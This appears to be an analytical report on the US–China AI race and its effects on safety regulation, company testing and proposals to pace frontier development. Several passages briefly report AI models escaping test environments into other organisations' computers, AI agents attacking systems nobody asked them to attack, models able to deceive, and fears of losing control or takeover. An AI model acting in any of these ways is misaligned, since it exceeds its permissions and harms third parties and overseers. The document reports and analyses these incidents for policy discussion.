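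The result also depends on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues point to public statements by researchers, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that leaders are coming to see it as worse. Those signs show growing concern, but not how a president compares a catastrophe with a Chinese victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he puts a high value on coming first. Two of the moratorium paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely.

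Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a single decision, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms over time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and both firms are in danger whenever the leading firm is ahead of that research. In one pattern of behaviour, the follower always races, while the leader goes a certain distance beyond what is safe and then waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up. When the firms are tied, both pause unless they are already too far beyond what is safe.

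According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the firms in this model may race forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high enough. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to slow down together.

This last finding seems to contradict Armstrong's result that information is dangerous, but the effect of information depends on how often the rivals choose their safety level. If they choose only once, learning that the race is close gives them a reason to cut safety. If they meet repeatedly, each can avoid cutting safety as long as it sees the other doing the same. Openness is therefore more useful with an agreement than without one, provided the rivals can check what they are told.

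### What people did in an AI race experiment

The models assume that people work out their best choice and make it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each participant playing a company in a technological race.

In every round, each player chose either Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved them forward one step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

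Unsafe moves created a risk of a "setback" that wiped out a player's earnings from the race, but only if the player won or tied. The risk was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% risk.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect 61 points each when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%. Yet players often chose Unsafe in all three groups. The main analysis covers 338 participants and leaves out the first round.

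| Maximum risk | Participants | Average share of Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

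The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first results had surprised them. Its players chose Unsafe more often, but this is weak evidence that the lower risk was the reason. They played at a different time, and 69% of them were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once the analysis controlled for such differences, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer statistically significant.

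The findings about rivalry are exploratory, meaning that nobody predicted them in advance. The clearest is that players tended to follow a rival's Unsafe move with one of their own. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high when the rival had chosen Unsafe as when the rival had chosen Safe. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks.

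The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often. This result was barely significant when the analysis included the player's first move (p = 0.048), and not significant without it (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. Perhaps habitual risk-takers got ahead and kept taking risks.

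The experiment also left out two things that matter most for AI, harm to the rival and harm to everyone else. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, while a serious AI accident could harm others too. This might make real developers more careful, because they would not want to hurt other people, or less careful, because others would suffer much of the harm. Stafford and colleagues found that their main results also held when a disaster harmed only the state responsible, so an experiment with private risk can still show some of the effects of a race, but not how people treat dangers to others.

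Every pair also competed under the same rules. Nobody played alone or for a prize that both players could win, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people choose Unsafe more often. They might have chosen it just as often without a rival, since it paid more in each round. The results therefore don't support the paper's advice to focus on reducing competitive pressure, although that advice may still be right.

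Earlier experiments on contests come closer to providing the missing comparison. In the experiments Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often took bigger risks when more of the reward went to the winner or when they had little chance of winning. But the effect varied with the rules and with players' earlier results, and few of these contests repeatedly offered players an option that was both faster and more dangerous.

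### What the pessimistic results assume

The bleakest predictions depend on the winner taking nearly everything and on a small advantage being enough to win. Both are doubtful if AI advances spread across borders within months, but more plausible if AI greatly speeds up its own development.

Armstrong's model also assumes that a disaster is no worse than a hated rival's success. If a team instead values a disaster at −C rather than 0, the same reasoning as before gives a safety level of Δ(1 + C)/e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40% if C is 1, and to zero if C is at least 2.3.

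But if the two teams are exactly level, they take no precautions, however terrible the disaster, because the smallest cut in safety would guarantee a win and so each team keeps undercutting the other. In the moratorium model, equally matched states can hold back because a state that races may still lose, and because they can't make tiny cuts. Real developers can make small cuts, such as ending a test a week early, but these rarely guarantee victory. Complete recklessness is therefore unlikely even in a close race, though some loss of safety is quite likely.

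Another assumption is that precautions always slow development. They often do, but a serious accident can cause a longer delay, as the Apollo fire did for NASA. Safety work can also make a product more reliable and so easier to sell. If the benefits of enough safety work outweigh the delay, competition could encourage some precautions, although probably not those against rare disasters that customers never see.

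In most of the models, the speed of safety research is also fixed in advance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the US–China race as a contest between two identical players, lists this among its limitations. A government can change that speed by paying for more research, which gives it a middle option between racing and pausing.

Finally, the models assume that the rival is racing for the same prize. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American developers who cut safety to stay ahead of China are taking a risk that the rivalry doesn't yet require, and their haste could prompt China to start racing.

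## Has fear of China weakened or strengthened government rules on AI safety?

In models of an AI race, each developer decides how careful to be. A government can instead require every company to run the same tests, so that none gains by skipping them. But American law doesn't bind developers in China, and a president who fears China may think a domestic safety rule would help it compete.

Fear of China has weakened American rules on how companies test AI, although many officials and companies had other reasons to oppose those rules. But it has tightened the rules on who can buy advanced chips. China's own AI rules are binding and in some ways strict, mainly because the Communist Party wants to control information.

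### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, describes in detail how rivalry undermines regulation. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every extra month of speed adds more to national security than oversight could. A government that believes this tries to win the AI race before it regulates.

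The belief spreads because each government can point to another that seems less strict. In January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, complained that President Biden's AI order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Chinese leaders also call AI a contest between major powers, and in 2023 they dropped some of the restrictions they had proposed for chatbots. American officials also press allies to relax their rules. Each government that relaxes its rules makes it harder for the next to keep its own, and every country ends up less protected.

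Abiri argues that sacrificing safety rules to compete with China makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules noticeably slow developers, and being first makes a country safer overall. He rejects all three assumptions.

He supports the first point with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. Leads are clearly short, but current estimates still put China three to ten months behind, so American companies have kept renewing their lead in the nearly two years since then.

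Abiri's evidence that rules cause little delay is weaker. Britain's financial regulator lets new firms test products under supervision, which cut the firms' average authorisation time by 40%. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress began reforming the process in 1992. These cases show that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, but a 9.9-month review would still use up the whole American lead on almost any current estimate. One of Abiri's Chinese examples also shows that rules can cause delay. Regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months in 2023, though most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks.

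The third assumption is that the security gained by being first outweighs the dangers of hurried development. Abiri replies that deregulation removes the tools a country needs against AI-assisted propaganda, cyberattacks and biological weapons, such as labels that show where a video came from and liability for companies that ignore foreseeable harm. A model is also a file that spies can copy, so a country that rushes to build a dangerous capability may soon face it in an enemy's hands. This is the strongest of his three points because it holds even if the lead is real. It is less persuasive about a government that races but protects its model files strictly.

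### The case for staying ahead

People who fear a Chinese lead can accept much of this and still oppose strict rules. An American law slows only companies under American jurisdiction. If it let a Chinese developer catch up, both sides would have more reason to cut back on safety than a developer with a comfortable lead has, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The law could then make the world less safe even if it made each American release safer. The Chinese government might also use the most capable AI for surveillance or military pressure, which American regulators could not prevent.

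*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for slower AI development, but only as far as democracies could slow down and still keep their lead.

Fear of China is a good argument against long approval procedures but a poor one against disclosure rules or short tests, which take little time. Suppose the lead over China is four months. A duty to publish a safety plan and report accidents would hardly delay a release. Two weeks of extra testing would use up about an eighth of the lead, and the delay wouldn't grow with each new model, because researchers can train the next one while testers examine the last. A ten-month approval process would use up the whole lead.

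Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, writes that Chinese companies would probably slow down if American ones did, because they own about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and learn much of what they know by copying American models. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI rules. The 5% excludes computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. A company that copies the leader can also keep improving until it catches up, so a long American pause could erase most of the lead before Chinese progress slowed.

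### What Washington did

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican Party had promised this in its July 2024 platform, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The platform's passage on AI didn't mention China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, compared American and Chinese rules a week after the revocation, when DeepSeek's R1 model had alarmed investors. China looks more like a justification officials added later than the original reason for revoking the order.

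The next target was state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, which would have blocked simple disclosure rules along with burdensome ones. Supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Although Congress was very worried about China, the Senate removed the ban from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1, after governors and senators of both parties objected that it would override laws protecting children, artists and consumers.

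The White House published its AI Action Plan, subtitled *Winning the Race*, the same month. It told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend AI money. But it also called for government tests of frontier models for national security risks, more research on understanding and controlling AI, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which terrorists could use to make a virus. Fear of foreign enemies probably made these safety measures easier for the administration to support. The plan's instruction to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk had much more to do with American politics than with China.

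After Congress declined a second time to override state AI laws, Trump signed an order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with burdensome AI laws, and again described a race with adversaries. But a president can't repeal a state law, and by the end of that year California and New York had both passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

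AI companies supported a single national standard, and they too cited global competition. They would have had reason to want one even without competition from China, since complying with differing state laws is expensive. The argument about China also predates today's AI. Abiri recounts that Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Because companies can use the same argument against both antitrust action and AI testing, it is weak evidence of why they oppose either.

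Hyams goes further and calls the China argument "a self-serving con", partly because the administration that uses it also allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China again. The reversal suggests that fear of China didn't always take priority, though the administration tightened its chip rules in November 2026. Export controls are the clearest case of fear of China making American AI rules stricter, but they don't make an American model safer for the people who use it.

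### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

On 13 September a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter regulation. Trump answered that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to Chen, who cites Reuters. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that Congress would not lead the way in regulating AI safety, and that losing the lead to China would threaten national security. Both men also said some guardrails were necessary.

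Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although a summit with President Xi Jinping had just made some progress. Two days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to handle AI policy. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary. Putting Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge suggests that the president sees AI largely as a security matter.

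In November Trump sounded more concerned about the risks. He told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, and after meeting Xi again he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. But Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

These answers are the best evidence that China influences the president's decisions, because he brought up China himself when asked about safety, but they can't show how much. In January 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to remove ten existing rules for every new one in every field, including many where China is no threat. A president with that policy would probably have resisted AI regulation even without concern about China, though perhaps with less support from Democrats.

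### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because Trump had ordered the government that day to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The company leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

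Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that the companies agreed to set up for frontier models:

- *Internal controls.* The company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. This covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the company should also make sure that its models don't hack other systems.
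- *An internal check.* A team inside the company confirms that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
- *An outside check.* An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- *Board oversight.* An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

This structure is sensible and resembles how large companies check their accounts. But cheating on accounts is illegal, whereas the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored its auditor would break a promise, but the government could not fine it. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but set no date.

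Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the accord as Washington's response to an alarming series of safety failures, including several in which AI models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. The pressure to act therefore came from accidents at American companies, which did not wait for Chinese developers to make the same promises. Rivalry may help explain why the government chose a voluntary agreement over a law, but Trump's general dislike of regulation does too. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

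### China's binding rules

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer AI services to its public to register their algorithms with the government, pass a security assessment and keep their models' answers in line with "core socialist values". Since September 2025, it has also required them to label AI-generated content. Abiri calls it "largely a myth" that Chinese developers face no restrictions, though American politicians sometimes speak as if this were true.

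China's 2023 rules were milder than the first draft, which would have required a licence for every service and demanded that models always tell the truth. Abiri treats the change as a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice. Part of the change probably was, since Chinese leaders wanted their companies to catch up with American chatbots. But that motive is hard to separate from an ordinary wish for economic growth, and no model could have met the demand to always tell the truth. Chinese officials also debate such changes in private, so their motives are harder to judge than those of American officials.

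The rules that stayed in place have more to do with the party's power than with foreign rivals. Hyams notes that in September 2026 China's minister of state security argued that AI threatened party rule and called for more control. Rules with this purpose may not prevent accidents. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests could still help someone break into a hospital's computers.

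More recent Chinese measures deal with such dangers directly. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that officials plan legislation covering AI systems from development to use. In September 2026 the government published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. This guidance, which is not law, lists loss of human control among the risks. The first version, in 2024, warned that AI might one day try to seize control from people, so Chinese officials were concerned about this before the recent American incidents.

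### Can safety become part of the competition?

Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist who covers Asian technology, argues that the two countries have begun to compete on safety. An analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 found that developers published a safety report for only 3.6% of them. Leading Chinese companies have since done more. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with tests by outside evaluators, and DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it.

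Thorbecke thinks self-interest is more likely to produce progress than an agreement between presidents, because an AI system that nobody can control is useless to its owner. She also says Chinese safety work weakens what she calls America's "but-China" argument, the claim that the United States can't slow down because China won't.

Rivalry could plausibly help here. A Chinese developer that wants foreign customers can answer American politicians' suspicions about its models by publishing its tests. The United States might then want to show that its own models are at least as safe, much as the Cold War rivals competed over living standards.

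The evidence so far is a handful of reports over a few weeks, and fear of the Chinese government or competition with American companies could explain them equally well. Competition might lead a company to publish a long report but give it little reason to delay a popular model because of a rare danger. A binding rule would add most when a popular model poses such a danger.

### Europe's retreat

The European Union also relaxed some of its plans, citing competitiveness as a reason. In February 2025 the European Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed law to help people harmed by AI sue for compensation. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. It largely kept the separate rules for the most capable models. China was only a small part of the reason, because European leaders were at least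 as worried about falling behind the United States. American officials and European companies had also asked for looser rules, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply with the Act were late. Relaxing the rules may do little to help Europe compete. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration and labour laws.

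### What Americans say they prefer

In polls, Americans usually choose safety over speed, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. The wording probably increased support for rules, because it included data security, which most people want whatever they think of AI. The survey's sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works to strengthen American competitiveness, so it had no obvious reason to favour this result.

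In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, polled about 1,000 people using a question that mentioned international competition more directly. Respondents chose between moving as fast as possible to make the United States the first country with extremely powerful AI and taking a careful approach that kept dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. But the question presented caution as a way to protect the country from its enemies, so even someone who feared China had a reason to choose it.

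None of these polls included a question about whether people would keep the rules if China then overtook the United States. Support for regulation would probably be lower on such a question, but we can't tell from these polls how much lower. All three polls also predate the security incidents of 2026, which may have made people more cautious. Many Americans seem to want both the rules and a lead in AI, since most people in the Gallup survey thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

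## Do AI companies take less care because of the rivalry?

American AI companies have cut the time they spend on safety tests and have published safety reports late, and some of their staff blame competition. In most documented cases, the competitor was another American company. Executives mention China mainly to explain why they can't slow down much, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic did in September 2026 when he asked the whole industry to slow down.

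### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported that staff had to fit the catastrophic-risk tests for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into only one week because managers had already set the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine the company's o3 model. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

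OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster. That is probably part of the explanation, since software can send a model thousands of harmful requests overnight. But automated tests mostly check for dangers that someone has already thought of, so they are a poor substitute for months of exploration by experts.

Other companies released models before explaining how they had tested them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published the model's first safety report three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and took six weeks to publish a report. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor, but it means that outsiders can't object until people are already using the model.

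### Which competitors did the companies have in mind?

In early 2023 Microsoft was hurrying to add a chatbot to its search engine before Google could respond. According to The New York Times, a Microsoft executive told staff that it would be a fatal error "to worry about things that can be fixed later". OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Financial Times attributed the short tests of o3 to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

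The best evidence that Chinese competition influenced a release comes from January 2025. After DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed investors, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini together with its safety report, but Altman had promised the model for about that date before R1 came out. On 2 February OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, and published its safety report more than three weeks later. DeepSeek may have hurried that launch, but so may Google, which had launched a similar product under the same name in December.

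The timing also suggests that the pressure to hurry came from American competitors. OpenAI squeezed its GPT-4o tests into a week in the spring of 2024, when Chinese models were much further behind than they were a year later. In an interview with ChinaTalk soon after R1's release, Amodei counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company that could build models at or near the frontier.

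Investors also put pressure on AI companies. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists profit and the companies' planned stock market listings among the obstacles to slowing down. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This implies that he expected shareholders to make that work harder.

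Companies cite China when they speak to lawmakers. Lawfare quotes a technology lobbyist who opposed state AI laws because the United States was "in a race with China". This argument may have little direct influence on how long a company tests its next model. But it can reduce safety indirectly if it persuades senators not to pass a federal law, because without one each company has to worry that its American competitors will test less than it does.

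### Safety promises that depend on competitors

The leading American developers publish frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and what protection they will add before releasing a dangerous model. Several of these frameworks allow weaker protection if a competitor is less careful. The table shows how these clauses developed.

| Company | Date of version | What the company said it might do |
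|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Loosen its restrictions in an emergency caused by a reckless "bad actor (such as a rogue state)" |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | "Lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Adopt some protections only if other developers adopted similar ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | "Adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
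| Anthropic | February 2026 | Continue training even if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance |

Anthropic's first exception was for something close to a geopolitical emergency. A year later, any careless developer could trigger it, and none of the later clauses distinguishes between foreign and American competitors.

Meta's February 2025 framework had a similar effect without mentioning competitors' safeguards. It reserved the strictest measures for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model could be exempt if someone else had already released an equally dangerous one.

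A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a company prevents little harm by withholding a model that can help people make biological weapons if another company has already released an equally capable one. OpenAI's clause also requires it to announce the change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own protection stronger than the other developer's. But if every company promises only to be somewhat more careful than the least careful one, a single reckless developer can lower the standard for all of them.

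Anthropic's change in February 2026 went furthest, because it weakened the company's 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for one company to make such a promise "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also pointed to a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety rules. Fear of China had contributed to that climate, so the rivalry may have contributed to the change, even though Kaplan was speaking about competitors in general. Under the new policy, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

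### What Chinese developers publish

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) dangers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office, tested a version of DeepSeek's R1 with a common jailbreak. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer requests about CBRN weapons than American frontier models.

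Some of these developers have done more since then. DeepSeek included safety tests in the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, and Thorbecke's examples from autumn 2026 also include Tencent and Moonshot. Alibaba came last, with a D−, in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 comparison of eight companies.

The same comparison gave a D to xAI and Meta, as well as to the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, and a C+ to Anthropic and OpenAI. The grades differed almost as much among American companies as between the two countries. Anthropic also has an interest in the subject, since its models compete with Chinese ones and it wants tighter controls on chips. Chinese companies may do more testing than they publish, because their government requires security assessments that are not public. The results show that some Chinese models had weak safeguards, but not that competition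 with the United States was the reason. A smaller company with less money and fewer chips might test less even without a foreign rival.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Dario Amodei used to think that slowing AI development was impossible. In January 2026, he still argued that autocracies would continue if democracies slowed, according to Puel (2026) in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*. In September, he called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

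Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He wrote that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable group of such agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

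He also said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling systems that can. Current models do show such behaviour, which gives researchers something useful to study. He thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

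- *Embedded evaluators.* Each company gives a team of outsiders the same continuing access as employees. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
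- *Coordination with authoritarian states.* Democratic governments seek agreements with countries such as China, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Embedded evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. An outside tester normally sees a finished model for a few days or weeks, and the company decides what to show. An embedded evaluator could also notice if a team skipped a test or a problem appeared during training.

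Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over China, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. That lead is three to ten months, which is less than the extra year or two he wanted, so he needs either an agreement with China or a larger lead. Anthropic's *2028* proposes stricter chip controls and action against the copying of American models, and says these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

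Bauschard sees a contradiction in this argument, because Amodei warns that advanced AI may escape human control yet assumes that it would obey the Chinese government. The criticism is partly unfair, since Amodei considers both possibilities. He writes that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and that even if they avoided it, China could dominate democracies militarily. But if losing control is the more likely outcome, it matters less which country's company builds advanced AI first, and a condition based on staying ahead becomes harder to defend.

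### Support, and two kinds of objection

The heads of the largest competing companies responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needed to be paced, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised to admit embedded evaluators and said OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption.

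The support was partly self-interested. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. Four days before the essay, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In a post that Mok (2026) reproduces in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Many members of Congress were also demanding action, so the companies had a reason to propose rules before somebody else did.

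David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but he objected to what they wanted from the government. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he rejected an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" and any approval process that would replace product liability, the rule that companies must pay for harm their products cause. He wrote that if the companies did not slow down voluntarily, people would know they were really seeking favourable regulation.

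Sacks is right that no law forces a company to train its next model as fast as possible. But a company that slows alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and antitrust law can punish competitors who agree to delay their products. Liability also works poorly for the worst dangers, because a company can't pay damages that exceed its value. Sacks and others also warned that slowing down would let China catch up. If that warning is correct, it applies to a voluntary slowdown too.

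Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, criticises the plan from the opposite direction in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and believes that Amodei is sincere. But he argues that the proposals all favour Anthropic, which was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic wants other companies to adopt tests it already carries out.

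Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Supervisors can work inside banks because the law requires it and the government can impose heavy fines. An evaluator whom Anthropic invites has no such power. Karpf predicts that evaluators paid much less than the engineers beside them would eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that those on similar salaries would depend on the same funders. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

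METR, the non-profit testing group that Amodei suggested for the job, has said that AI companies do not pay it for its evaluations. That partly answers the question about money, but METR still depends on the companies for access. An evaluator that cannot stop a release can still be useful if it can publish its findings. The most important detail is therefore whether Anthropic can prevent publication or end the arrangement after a critical report.

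### What had changed by December

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the first step had begun, with embedded evaluators working with Anthropic. The White House Accord of September had also called for outside checks at the other signatories. Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider limits on the pace of progress. He said Anthropic had taken several voluntary steps in this direction and hoped to formalise them.

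*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes parts of the proposal that answer both Sacks and Karpf. Under the proposal, a company that complied with the new law would still be liable for harm caused by carelessness, and states could pass stricter laws in most areas. Amodei also argued that the American advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the government had other ways to hold China back, such as three bills on chip exports and security.

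None of this amounted to a pause, which Amodei still called "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November. Amodei had said from the beginning that pacing did not mean stopping, so the release did not break his word. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has slowed down unless it says how fast it could have gone.

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal did not make it safe. This limits what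 a delayed release achieves, because a company can use an unreleased model to build a more powerful one.

By early December, Amodei had also said he would support a full pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Like CNAS, Anthropic argues in *2028* that a larger American lead would make AI safer, as the model by Armstrong and colleagues would also predict. But Anthropic cites examples of weak testing in China rather than an American release rushed by Chinese competition. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about the rivalry as doctrine and ignoring evidence against them.

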